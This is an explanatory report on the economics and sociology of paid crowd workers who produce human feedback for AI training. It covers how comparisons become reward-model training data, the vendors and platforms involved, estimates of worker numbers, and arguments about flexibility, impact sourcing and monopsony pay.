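# Crowd workers who supply feedback for AI alignment: the economics and sociology of their labour

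## How workers' judgments become training data, and who is paid along the way

Companies that build chatbots pay people to mark the better of two answers to the same question, write answers for the model to imitate, or score replies against a checklist. The companies use the results to adjust the model. These people are data workers, a term for anyone paid to produce, label or judge data used to train or test an AI system. *A Typology of AI Data Work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "AI data work" in much the same sense, including both data preparation and model evaluation. Many data workers are crowd workers, whom a company hires online by the task or the project, usually as independent contractors. The buyer is the AI developer or researcher who orders the data. Between buyer and worker there is usually a vendor, a company that recruits and manages the workers and sells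 their output.

Human judgment enters late in a chatbot's training. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* divides this training into three stages. In the first, the model learns the patterns of language from a huge body of unlabelled text, much of it from the web. In the second, the developer trains the model on examples that people have written or labelled. The third is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Paid workers supply the examples and ratings for the second and third stages. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as listing "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the training data for Claude 4. For the later Claude Opus 4.8, ConductAtlas quotes the company as naming three jobs that its workers do: "preference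 selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

### One comparison, from the screen to the model

Large developers publish little about how they collect these judgments, but the chipmaker NVIDIA has released a large set of comparisons together with the instructions it gave the workers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process, from some 40,000 comparisons to a retrained model.

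A task began with a prompt that a real user had typed into a chatbot. Two models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer, and the worker saw both answers along with any earlier conversation. The worker first checked whether the task was usable. Under the guidelines, workers had to skip prompts that contained personal data, asked for medical or legal advice, requested something harmful, or needed abilities the models lacked, such as browsing the internet. The worker then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and explained each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. Workers could use a search engine to check facts but could not use a chatbot. Finally, the worker compared the two answers on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", which had no option for a tie but a separate one for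 "neither response is valid". The worker also had to justify the choice in a sentence or two, so one comparison could take several hundred words of writing.

A preference label records a worker's choice. NVIDIA had three to five workers judge each pair of answers independently and discarded any pair that at least one worker had called invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three scores that agreed most. If those three were more than two points apart, it dropped the pair; otherwise, it averaged and rounded them. For example, if five workers give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3, where a plus sign favours the second answer, the −1 and −3 are dropped, the other three average 1.67, and the final label is +2. The label does not show that two of the five workers preferred the first answer. Agreement among the remaining scores was very high (0.89 on a measure that reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly),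 but Wang and colleagues attribute part of that to the filtering.

People cannot read all the answers a chatbot produces during training, so the developer uses the labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs its prediction as a single number. NVIDIA built its reward models from Meta's language model Llama 3.3 by adding a layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into that number.

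Workers supply choices, though, and the reward model has to output numbers. The usual link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When the two rewards are equal, the probability that a rater prefers A is one half. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A to B, setting the probability to 0.7 and solving for the gap gives rA − rB = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 90 to 10 split would give about 2.2. Only the gap matters, since adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

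Training reaches that gap by minimising the total penalty across labels. The penalty for each label is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the reward model assigned to the worker's choice. With a gap of zero, each of the 100 labels has a penalty of 0.69, for a total of about 69. With a gap of 0.85, the penalty is 0.36 for each of the 70 majority labels and 1.20 for each of the 30 minority labels, for a total of about 61, which is the lowest possible. If the gap grows to 3, the total rises to about 95 because the penalties for the minority labels are much larger. Minority labels therefore hold the reward gap down only if they aren't filtered out of the data. In practice, no pair gets 100 raters, and the reward model has to generalise from thousands of different pairs with one final label each. NVIDIA also used a scaled version of the penalty, in which "much better" weighs more than "slightly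 better".

The last step is tuning the chatbot. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure compares each score with the average of the others. Training makes answers that score above that average more likely and those below it less likely. No worker reviews the answers or the scores. NVIDIA tuned Llama 3.3 in this way, and its score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

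Quirks in the labels, or in the instructions given to workers, can carry over into the reward model. NVIDIA told workers on coding tasks to look for helpful comments and good style as well as correct code. A reward model trained on those labels alone did little better than chance (54.8 per cent) at picking out correct programs in a test where only correctness counted, and Wang and colleagues suspect the instructions were the cause. The reward model trained on the English labels also seemed to favour longer answers. It ranked a good short answer above a flawed short one 84.6 per cent of the time, but only 59.8 per cent when the flawed answer was longer. The drop was much smaller, from 84.7 to 78.3 per cent, for the model trained on labels in other languages. Those labels came from a different vendor, with different workers and prompts, so it's hard to say which of these made the difference.

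### The other tasks

Comparison is the best documented kind of feedback work, and there are several others.

*Writing example answers.* The worker receives a prompt and writes the reply that a good chatbot should give. The developer trains the model to reproduce such replies, mostly in the second of the three training stages. The work is slow, and the quality of an answer about tax law, for example, is limited by how well the worker knows tax law.

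In *grading*, the worker scores one answer on a fixed scale, as NVIDIA's workers did before they moved to comparing answers. Developers use grades to test finished models as well as to train new ones. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an article for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva notes that data workers increasingly check released chatbots for accuracy and harmful content.

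Some workers write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a model's answers. For a question about a child's fever, a doctor might award five points for naming the temperature at which to seek help and take off ten for recommending aspirin. The doctor writes the rubric once, and other people or a model can then use it to score any number of answers. When a model does the scoring in place of a person, the scores are called AI feedback.

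In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, the worker tries to get the model to produce something it should refuse, such as abuse or instructions for a crime, and labels the model's responses. The developer uses the labels to train the model to refuse such requests. The worker has to read the harmful material and often has to think it up.

The skills this work requires range from careful reading to professional expertise. Privacy International distinguishes general labellers from experts, such as doctors who label medical data and lawyers who label legal answers. NVIDIA made similar distinctions within a single project, requiring a relevant degree for science questions, experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency for tasks in other languages.

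### Three ways to supply the labour

The oldest arrangement is the open marketplace. Amazon launched the best-known one, Mechanical Turk, in 2005, and closed it in September 2026. A buyer posted a batch of small tasks and set the price of each, the number of workers who should do it and the time allowed. Workers browsed the list and chose which tasks to do. Amazon allowed prices as low as one cent, and most tasks paid a few cents. Amazon also charged the buyer a commission of at least 20 per cent on top of the workers' pay. A researcher who wanted three opinions on each of 1,000 pairs of answers, at 20 cents an opinion, would have paid $600 to workers and $120 or more to Amazon.

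The buyer then accepted or rejected each piece of work. Workers whose work was rejected lost the payment and ended up with a worse record, which mattered because buyers could restrict tasks to people who had a good record or had passed a qualifying test. Amazon treated the workers as independent contractors, so minimum wage and overtime rules did not apply to them. It left quality control to the buyers, who had to write the instructions and catch careless workers themselves. Machine-learning researchers still used the site heavily, for instance to build SQuAD, a collection of questions and answers for testing reading comprehension.

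On a managed platform, the vendor takes over most of those chores. Scale AI runs Outlier and the older Remotasks, and competes with Surge AI and Mercor, among others. The buyer orders a dataset or a team of people with certain skills. The vendor tests and trains applicants, hands out the tasks, checks the results and sets the pay. According to Privacy International, former Scale employees have described a system like surge pricing, in which pay varies with the number of available workers and the urgency of the order. Privacy International also reports that many platforms require unpaid training courses before the first paid task. Some platforms put a timer on each task and return it to the common pool if the worker takes too long. Prolific, which developed around academic surveys, is closer to the open marketplace because the researcher sets the task and the payment and picks participants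 by their background.

How a vendor manages its workers may affect the data they produce. Scale supplied NVIDIA's workers for general, science and coding tasks, and Translated, a translation company, supplied those for other languages. Scale's workers mostly gave firm verdicts ("better"), while the scores from Translated's workers clustered around the middle of the range. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two vendors may train people to judge more or less boldly, but add that the prompts in other languages may have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality.

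The third arrangement is the outsourcing firm, a vendor such as Sama or TELUS Digital that employs data workers on site, often in a lower-wage country. Crowd workers instead work through a platform account, and many platforms pay them for a task only if the client approves the result. These types can overlap. Silva lists Appen among the outsourcing firms, yet Appen also relies on independent "contributors", and Privacy International describes people who watch their screens for Appen tasks because they cannot tell when the next one will appear. One arrangement can also operate through another, as when vendors such as Appen and Clickworker connect to a crowdsourcing system that Microsoft hosts.

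### Where the money and the information go

Workers receive only part of what the buyer pays. On Mechanical Turk the buyer could see how much went to the worker and how much to Amazon, but on a managed platform the buyer pays the vendor, the vendor pays the worker, and the worker often doesn't know how much the vendor keeps. Privacy International notes that platforms typically keep a percentage of the task payment and don't usually tell workers how large it is or how they calculate it. Public information about pay tends to come from the vendors, sometimes through a customer. Wang and colleagues, for example, relay Scale's explanation that it bases pay on the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, and Translated's statement that its active workers earn at least their local minimum wage.

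Buyers rarely depend on one vendor. Silva used public sources to count at least 30 intermediaries that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The count covers all AI data work, including labelling for self-driving cars, and is probably incomplete because Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which services they used. Vendors, however, often depend on one or two buyers, and a single client can provide 14 to 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue. Google accounted for roughly 30 per cent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. Appen then cut its costs by $13.5 million and laid off at least 100 direct employees, but nobody has published the number of contributors who lost work.

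Prompts and instructions pass down this chain, and labels and written justifications pass back up, mostly without the names of the people and companies involved. Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it, and some did not know what their labels were for, because the projects had names like "Crab Generation" and "Pillbox Bratwurst", according to a 2023 investigation by The Verge cited by Privacy International. The buyer may know equally little about the worker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and that outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted them.

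### How many people do this work

Nobody has a good count of data workers. Labour force surveys rarely count them separately, and platforms treat their numbers as a trade secret. The most widely repeated figure comes from *Working Without Borders*, a 2023 World Bank study by Datta, Chen and colleagues, which estimates that there are between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers. The range covers everyone who finds paid tasks through a website or app and does them online, including software developers, designers and translators. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* nevertheless repeats it as a count of "data laborers". Organisations that write about data workers specifically give vaguer figures. GIZ, the German development agency, writes of "millions" in *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), and WageIndicator writes of "tens of millions"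 in *AI Runs on Human Labour* (2026).

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 435 million | People who did any online gig task in the past 12 months | Datta and colleagues |
| 132.5 million | The part of the 435 million for whom gig work is a main activity, by hours and income | Datta and colleagues |
| 154 million | Different people registered on online gig platforms | Datta and colleagues |
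| 52 million | Registered gig workers who are active, inferred from web traffic | Datta and colleagues |
| "Tens of millions" | People on whose work AI depends | WageIndicator |
| "Millions" | Data workers, including content moderators | GIZ |
| About 50,000 | People with access to one buyer's feedback platforms over 11 months | The Next Web |
| Over 6,400 | People who worked on one published dataset | Wang and colleagues |

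The two ends of the World Bank range come from different methods. For the lower one, the team listed 545 platforms, found the number of registered workers for about 60 per cent of them, and used a statistical model to estimate the rest from web traffic. Because a typical worker has signed up to 1.83 platforms, the team divided the total by that number to get 154 million people. This figure leaves out much of China, where traffic data are hard to get, and includes people who registered once and never came back. Using website visits, the team estimated that about 52 million were active, although the chapter's conclusion gives 60 million.

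The higher figure comes from an online survey in 17 low- and middle-income countries. Of the 7,015 people who completed it, 956 had done online gig work in the past year. The team applied each country's share of gig workers to its number of internet users, then used web traffic to scale the results up to whole regions. For instance, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had an estimated 17.5 million gig workers and account for about 81 per cent of visits to gig platforms from sub-Saharan Africa, which gave an estimate of 21.7 million for the region. Adding a rough figure for North America from an older study brought the world total to 435 million. The team then tested the method against estimates based on Vietnam's official labour force survey. The results for Vietnam and the Philippines were within about 20 per cent of those estimates for people who do gig work as a main activity, but more than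 four times too high for all gig workers. The estimate of 132.5 million main workers is therefore much more reliable than the 435 million.

The World Bank's range for the number of online gig workers doesn't show how many of them produce data for AI. Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, stresses that the Bank's definition covers both freelancing and micro-tasks, the small jobs closest to data labelling. One of the earlier studies that Datta and colleagues review estimated that micro-task platforms took in $0.1 billion of a $2 billion online gig market in 2013. That figure measures revenue rather than workers and dates from long before chatbots, but it suggests that much of the total could be other kinds of work. The range also misses some data workers, because it leaves out employees of outsourcing firms, who don't find their work on a platform.

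Almost every count is inflated because it includes everyone who registered. Mechanical Turk had more than 500,000 registered workers in 2011, and Amazon advertised a workforce of that size for years afterwards, but research from around 2018 found only about 2,000 people working on the site at any given moment. The counts from single buyers and projects at the bottom of the table are more reliable, but they cannot be added together because one person may work for several vendors and appear in several buyers' totals. Headcounts also do not show how much each person works. NVIDIA's 40,000 comparisons, at three to five judgments each, come to between 19 and 32 judgments per worker, whereas the 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's platforms average more than 2,600 per person.

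Estimates of the money involved are also unsettled. Silva cites a forecast of $10.2 billion in revenue for the sector by 2034, while *Behind the Algorithms*, from the German development ministry (BMZ), forecasts that data labelling alone will pass $57 billion by 2030. One vendor, Surge AI, took in more than $1.2 billion in 2024, according to AI for Social Impact's *Data Workers*.

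## The view that feedback work is a flexible opportunity

Vendors, some economists and many data workers see feedback work as a good option for people who need to earn money around other commitments. A crowd worker has no commute and usually no fixed shift, and can stop when a child comes home from school or a better job turns up. On this view, even pay that looks low to an outsider is more than the workers would otherwise earn, and restricting the work could leave them worse off.

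### What a worker's choice reveals

The argument rests on revealed preference, the economic idea that people's free choices show what they prefer. Nobody forces a crowd worker to accept a task. If a woman in Manila spends an evening comparing chatbot answers for $3 an hour, she has presumably judged it better than her alternatives, including resting. An outsider who thinks $3 is too little knows less about her options than she does. Taking the work away would leave her with an alternative she had already turned down. A new rule that makes each label more expensive could do this unintentionally, because the buyer may order fewer labels or the vendor may start accepting only graduates.

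The lowest pay that a person will accept for a job is her reservation wage. Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, express the choice as an inequality. A job pays w an hour, and has pleasant features worth a to the worker and unpleasant ones worth d. Her next best use of the hour is worth ω. If she works, then

w + a − d ≥ ω

This doesn't show how far the pay could fall before she quit. Horton and Chilton looked for that point by lowering pay until workers quit. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to click back and forth between two bars on a screen, in blocks of ten. Each block paid slightly less than the last, and workers could see the rate and stop whenever they liked. In the first experiment, with 92 workers, the twelfth block paid 0.31 cents and the thirteenth 0.29 cents. A worker who took ten seconds per block and stopped after the twelfth would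 have a reservation wage of about $1.09 an hour. The median estimate was $1.38 an hour.

Estimates like this depend heavily on the task and the method. *The Online Laboratory* (2010), which describes another early Mechanical Turk experiment, puts the median at $0.14 an hour for transcribing paragraphs of text. Some of Horton and Chilton's workers also seemed to aim for totals divisible by five, so their stopping point may reflect a target rather than the value of their time. Seven years later, after seeing the $1.38 come up in arguments about pay, Horton called it "a silly number that shouldn't anchor wages" in *Performative economics, or how my paper is used in wage negotiations*.

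### Flexibility as part of the pay

The inequality also suggests why flexible work might pay less. Suppose a parent could earn $12 an hour in an office but would give up $4 of it to work at home. She would accept home-based work for anything above $8 an hour. If enough people feel as she does, buyers can fill home-based jobs at lower rates, and part of the pay gap is money that workers are willing to give up for flexibility.

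*Bringing Work Home* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2024) reports a field experiment in India that measured how much difference flexibility makes. The researchers recruited 1,670 households in and around Kolkata, each with a woman who was not in the labour force. More than two thirds of the women had never worked for pay. The researchers offered randomly chosen women a month of part-time work recording speech in Hindi or Bengali, which would help to train language models. The work paid up to one rupee a task, or about $50 for all 4,000 tasks. The rate was the same in every offer, but the working conditions differed.

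| Conditions of the job offered | Women who started work |
|---|---|
| In a nearby office, without children | 15% |
| At home, fixed hours, children kept away | 29% |
| At home, free choice of hours, children kept away | 29% |
| At home, fixed hours, children allowed nearby | 46% |
| At home, free choice of hours, children allowed nearby | 48% |

Flexible arrangements more than tripled the number of women who took the job, but being able to choose their own hours made no significant difference. These women valued being at home with their children beside them. The experience also made some of them more willing to take other work. When the researchers made a new round of job offers two to three months later, women who had earlier been offered a more flexible job were 5 percentage points more likely to start.

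Working at home also lowered hourly earnings. Among women who had agreed to work in the office, those whom the researchers randomly switched to working from home were 20 per cent slower and 4 per cent less accurate. They worked in shorter stretches, with more interruptions. Because the job paid by the task, a woman who worked a fifth more slowly earned about a fifth less per hour. The office and home jobs paid the same rate, so this loss came from the conditions of work, and the experiment doesn't show that vendors pay lower rates because workers value flexibility.

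### The survey that Scale commissioned

Scale AI, the vendor that runs Outlier, has made the case for the United States with *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a study by the consultancy Oxford Economics. The consultancy emailed a random selection of American workers on Outlier in October 2025 and kept 914 responses after removing contradictory and incomplete ones. Of these workers, 84 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the American workforce. Income attracted 94 per cent of them to the work, and flexibility attracted 91 per cent. Among those who valued flexibility, half wanted hours that didn't clash with another job, and 31 per cent needed to be available for children or others in their care.

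Scale AI's own summary, *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), adds that two in ten of the workers live with a disability. One liked the work "because I can work or not work based on how my symptoms are". For someone in that position, the alternative may be no paid work at all, so this is perhaps the strongest part of the case. But the disability figure doesn't appear in Oxford Economics' report, so readers can't check how the question was worded.

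Scale paid for the study, was consulted on the survey questions and had to approve publication of the results. The survey also covers only one vendor in one rich country. People were less likely to answer if they had left Outlier because the tasks ran out or the pay was too low, and Oxford Economics doesn't say how many people it invited. The study reports what the workers spent their earnings on but not what they earned per hour, so it can't show how much pay, if any, they gave up for flexibility.

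Scale describes the earnings as supplementary because 94 per cent of the surveyed workers had other work, studies or caring duties. But that figure includes retired people and freelancers who were looking for a job. Only 35 per cent had a full-time or part-time job elsewhere, and another 15 per cent were self-employed. Nearly half of respondents spent at least 20 hours a week on Outlier, and 87 per cent used the money for living costs, so many may depend on it more than Scale's description suggests.

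The study estimates that data annotation added $5.7 billion to American GDP in 2024. Oxford Economics first estimated the industry's revenue at between $2.7 billion and $5.0 billion. It then entered the midpoint into an input-output model, which traces how spending in one industry passes to others. By this estimate, vendors and their workers added $2.1 billion directly, suppliers added $1.6 billion, and people throughout the supply chain added the other $2.0 billion by spending their wages.

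The study also counts 9,000 full-time jobs and about 200,000 "earning opportunities", meaning people who earned something from the work. Even if all $2.1 billion had gone to those 200,000 people, they would have averaged about $10,500 each for the year.

Oxford Economics states that all of these figures are gross, meaning that they do not subtract what the same people and money would have produced otherwise. If a teacher labels data instead of tutoring, the model counts her labelling without deducting the lost tutoring. This is a serious gap for the revealed-preference argument, which is about how much better the work is than the next best alternative. The survey gives some idea of this difference, as 93 per cent of respondents said they would look for other income if the work disappeared, 39 per cent said they would cut their spending and 13 per cent said they would borrow.

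### Impact sourcing and the Nairobi trial

Supporters have gone further and claimed that the work can lift people in poorer countries out of poverty. Leila Janah founded Samasource, later called Sama, in 2008 to bring digital work to poor people. The company split large projects into small tasks that people with basic English could do after a few weeks of training. Giving outsourced work to people whom formal employers usually pass over is called impact sourcing. Sama began as a non-profit and became a for-profit business in 2019. It later labelled toxic text for OpenAI, and in November 2026 announced that it was winding down.

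The best evidence for impact sourcing comes from a randomised trial of Sama's programme. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, studied 1,115 applicants, mostly young people from low-income areas of the city. They assigned 281 to a control group and 286 to a ten-day course in digital skills. The other 548 took the same course and received a referral for a job at Sama's Nairobi office, where the work included tagging images for machine learning. Because referrals were random, the comparison doesn't depend on the assumption that people choose what is best for them.

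About two and a half years after they joined the study, people in the referral group were earning 37 per cent more than the control group, which averaged 13,440 Kenyan shillings a month. Their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower, against 30 per cent in the control group, and they worked six more hours a week. The gain in earnings was 60 per cent for women and 26 per cent for men. They also rated their lives about half a point higher on a scale from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. These averages cover everyone who got a referral, but only half of them ever worked at Sama. If the referral helped mainly by leading to a job there, the gain for those who worked there was roughly twice as large.

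The course alone had no clear effect on earnings or employment by the end of the trial. After 16 months, by one measure, people who had only taken the course were earning less than the control group. Atkin and colleagues think the course raised these people's hopes of a technical job, so they held out for one. The men later found work in other industries, but the women showed no similar recovery.

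The job was so valuable because there were few other good ones. Informal jobs made up 83.6 per cent of Kenyan employment in 2018, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*. Sama's pay and benefits were worth $301 a month on average, or about $1.52 an hour for 22 nine-hour shifts. This is very low by American standards but about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. Workers also had health care and a pension.

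The trial is good evidence that a steady job in data work can help poor people, but much weaker evidence about crowd work. Sama's workers were employees with fixed shifts in an office, so they had security that crowd workers lack but little of their flexibility. The results at 16 months are also unreliable, because the response rate was 29 percentage points lower in the referral group than in the control group. By the final survey the two rates were about equal, at around 85 per cent. The trial also does not show how many jobs impact sourcing creates, because Sama had a limited number of vacancies and some of the people who got them through the study may have taken places that other applicants would have filled.

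### Hopes of a career in AI

Supporters also present data work as a way into better jobs. Three quarters of the workers in Oxford Economics' survey hoped to use their new skills in a later job in AI or technology. The survey covered current workers, so it can't show how many will succeed, but interviews in India give some idea of what can happen to workers with these hopes.

For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Google researchers Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 Indian annotators, most of whom worked for annotation companies and labelled images or video for self-driving cars. All 25 had a degree or were finishing one, nearly always in engineering or technology. Almost all had joined because they wanted to be part of the AI boom, and more than half saw annotation as a first step towards becoming an AI engineer. Recruiters encouraged this belief by testing applicants on programming languages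 such as C and Java, although none of the 25 ever had to write code on the job.

Only one of the 25 had moved into data science, and he did so through online courses rather than his annotation work. A manager at an annotation company in Kenya estimated that about 10 per cent of annotators could move into more technical roles, but the researchers suspected the true share was lower. Annotators were often promoted to checking other people's work within six months, but only two people had risen beyond the senior checking grade. Annotators typically stayed for 12 to 18 months. They worked unpaid overtime, and companies raised the daily target once most people could meet it.

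Most of the graduates Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed spoke fairly well of the work. They were proud that AI systems depended on their labels. Some liked how easy it was to get started, and one enjoyed a video project because it let her see snow. The group was small, and about a third had lost a job during the pandemic, so their experience may not be typical. But it suggests that people can value the work even when they are misled about where it leads.

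### Whether a free choice shows fair terms

A worker's choice can show that she prefers a job to her alternatives without showing that the terms are fair. Suppose an hour of comparisons is worth $10 to a buyer and the least the worker would accept is $2. Any wage between those amounts leaves both better off than no deal, so she would accept $2.50 as well as $9. Her lack of good options explains why she would take the lower wage, but that doesn't make it fair for the buyer to get $7.50 of the $8 gain while she gets 50 cents.

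The argument also assumes that the worker knows what she is choosing. The Indian annotators took jobs that looked more technical than they were. On a platform with unpaid training, a worker who has put in ten hours may accept tasks she would have refused at the start, because she can't get those hours back.

Defenders can reply that experience corrects such mistakes, since someone who has worked on a platform for three months knows roughly what it pays. They can also say that the vendor didn't cause the worker's poverty, and that if the buyer leaves because the terms are unfair, the worker loses even her 50 cents.

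That is a good argument against banning or boycotting the work, but a weaker one against improving the terms. With a minimum wage of $5 in the example, the buyer would still gain $5 an hour, and the worker's gain would rise from 50 cents to $3. But a buyer who valued the hour at only $4 would drop the task, and its workers would be worse off. How often each outcome occurs depends on how much more the labels are worth to buyers than they now pay, and on whether workers can easily find work elsewhere.

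## The view that buyers have the power to hold pay down

The worker in the earlier example would accept $2 for an hour that is worth $10 to the buyer, and where her wage settles between the two depends on competition among buyers. When many buyers want the work and workers can switch easily, a buyer that offers $5 loses its workers to one that offers $6, and rivals bid the wage up towards $10. Some economists think this bidding is weak in online data work. They attribute the low pay to buyers' monopsony power, which means that few workers leave when pay falls, so buyers can pay them less than the value they add.

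The word "monopsony" dates from 1933 and comes from the Greek for a single buyer, but it can also describe a market with many buyers. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, measure a buyer's power by the labour supply elasticity, which is the percentage change in labour offered to a buyer when its pay changes by one per cent. This power depends on how readily workers would move to other buyers, so one buyer among hundreds can have it, and a very large buyer can have little.

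### From the elasticity to the wage

Suppose each hour of labelling is worth v to a buyer, who pays everyone the same hourly wage w. Workers offer L hours at that wage, so the buyer's profit is (v − w) × L.

A small rise in the wage, Δw, brings in L × e × Δw/w extra hours, where e is the elasticity. The buyer gains v − w on each of them. But it also has to pay Δw more for each of the L hours that it would have had anyway. It pays to keep raising the wage until the gain equals the cost:

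(v − w) × L × e × Δw/w = L × Δw

Cancelling L and Δw and rearranging gives the wage that earns the buyer the most:

w = v × e / (1 + e)

For example, suppose an hour of work is worth $10 to the buyer, the elasticity is 4 and the buyer gets 100 hours at $8. Paying 1 per cent more, or $8.08, would bring in about four more hours. The buyer would gain about $2 on each of these, or $8 in all. But it would also pay an extra 8 cents for each of the original 100 hours, which comes to $8, so it has no reason to raise pay.

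| Elasticity | Hours lost if pay falls by 1% | Wage as a share of value | Wage for an hour worth $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 9% | $0.91 |
| 2 | 2% | 67% | $6.67 |
| 4 | 4% | 80% | $8.00 |

With perfect competition, the elasticity is infinite and the wage equals the full $10. But Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 studies of employers ranging from hospitals to retailers and found a median elasticity of 1.9. By this rule, workers would be paid about two thirds of what they produce.

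The rule assumes that a buyer can't pay each worker a different rate. If a buyer could, it would raise pay only for workers who wouldn't take the job otherwise, so it would hire more people. But it could also keep each worker's pay close to the least she would accept.

### What happened when pay varied on Mechanical Turk

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated the elasticity on Mechanical Turk in two ways and got around 0.1 with both.

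The first used about 645,000 batches of tasks that some 41,000 buyers posted between January 2014 and August 2017. Programs checked the site every few minutes and recorded how long each batch stayed up before workers had taken all of it. If workers respond strongly to pay, better-paid batches should disappear much sooner. In the raw data, better-paid batches stayed up longer, presumably because buyers pay more for tasks that are long or dull.

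To separate the effect of pay from that of the task, the researchers used double machine learning. They trained one algorithm to predict a batch's pay from its title, description, keywords, size, time limit and other details, and another to predict from the same information how long the batch would stay up. They trained the algorithms on one half of the data and made predictions for the other half, then swapped the halves, so that no algorithm made predictions for batches it had been trained on. They then compared the two algorithms' errors. Suppose the first algorithm predicts a reward of 15 cents but the buyer offers 20. If pay matters, the batch should fill faster than the second algorithm predicts. A batch that paid 1 per cent more than predicted filled only 0.08 per cent faster.

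This works only if the description captures whatever else makes a task attractive. Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher sets the pay at random, and Dube and colleagues reanalysed five earlier ones. In three of them, the experimenters first posted a simple task asking workers whether they wanted to hear about future work. They randomly split those who said yes into groups and offered each group the same new task at a different rate of pay, which the other groups could not see. In one experiment, the task was to mark product reviews as positive or negative. Of 600 workers offered 3 cents, 357 accepted, compared with 371 of the 600 offered 5 cents. Raising pay by two thirds brought in only 4 per cent more workers. In another, the task was to think of uses for a brick, and 52 per cent of workers accepted it for no pay, compared with 69 per cent at 25 cents.

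The other two experiments offered workers who had just finished a task more work at a randomly chosen rate. One was the transcription experiment from *The Online Laboratory*, where the elasticity was 0.23. The other asked more than 5,000 workers to tag images of old census pages, and the elasticity was only 0.05. Among workers in that experiment who spent more than ten hours on the site and worked mainly for money, it was 0.12, which is still very low.

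The three experiments that offered new tasks were each too small to show much on their own, and in two of them the effect of pay could have been zero. All three also used people who had volunteered for more work and may have been keener than most. But all five experiments and the site-wide data gave elasticities below 0.25, on tasks that paid from a few cents to $1.50, so the low figure is unlikely to be an accident of one design.

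Under the simple rule, an elasticity of 0.1 means workers get 9 per cent of the value they produce. The 2018 working paper by Dube and colleagues gives a slightly higher figure, "less than 20%", because it adds one elasticity for starting a batch to another for staying to do more tasks. If each were 0.1, their sum would be 0.2, and workers would get 17 per cent.

### Why thousands of buyers did not bid pay up

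Mechanical Turk didn't work like a competitive market, even though anyone could post a task and a worker could switch buyers with a click. Suresh Naidu, one of the economists behind the study, gave several reasons in an interview with Good Authority, *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren't* (2018). About 10 per cent of buyers posted 98 to 99 per cent of the tasks, so the number of buyers was misleading. The search page was also crude, and workers often relied on outside forums to find good tasks.

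Workers couldn't see the most useful piece of information, the hourly wage. They could see that a task paid 20 cents, but not whether it would take one minute ($12 an hour) or five ($2.40 an hour). They also couldn't tell from the site whether the buyer often rejected good work. Finding out took unpaid time, which was often not worth spending on a task that paid a few cents. Some workers also like tagging pictures and hate transcription, so they will keep tagging when the rate drops.

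Unpaid qualification tests and training make it even harder for workers to switch platforms. Suppose a worker earns $9 an hour on one platform and could earn $10 on another after three hours of unpaid training. The training costs her $27 in lost earnings, which takes 27 hours at the new rate to recover. If she expects the new project to last only a week or two, she may reasonably stay where she is, and the first platform can pay $1 less without losing her.

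Amazon could have made tasks easier to compare, for instance by letting workers sort them by likely hourly pay. VoxEU's *Monopsony in online labour markets* suggests that Amazon may have had little reason to do so, because designing the marketplace in the buyers' favour was profitable if buyers were more likely than workers to leave for another site.

### Objections to the estimate

The experiments measured whether people accepted a particular task when it was offered. Someone who takes an underpaid task loses a few minutes and may not bother to look for a better one, but three months with an underpaying vendor gives a worker much more reason to look. Caldwell and colleagues cite a study of ordinary employers by Bassier and Manning in which the elasticity was between 1 and 2 in the short run, which corresponds to wages of 50 to 67 per cent of value, and between 4 and 6 in the long run, which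 corresponds to 80 to 86 per cent. If the difference is similar in data work, 9 per cent would be far too low an estimate of what long-term workers receive.

A buyer may also have the power to hold pay down without using it. Nobody observed what the labels on Mechanical Turk were worth, so the researchers inferred it by assuming that buyers chose the most profitable wage. In VoxEU they add the condition "if requesters are fully exploiting their market power". Some buyers clearly weren't doing so. For example, the Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, set a minimum wage for crowd work in the research it paid for.

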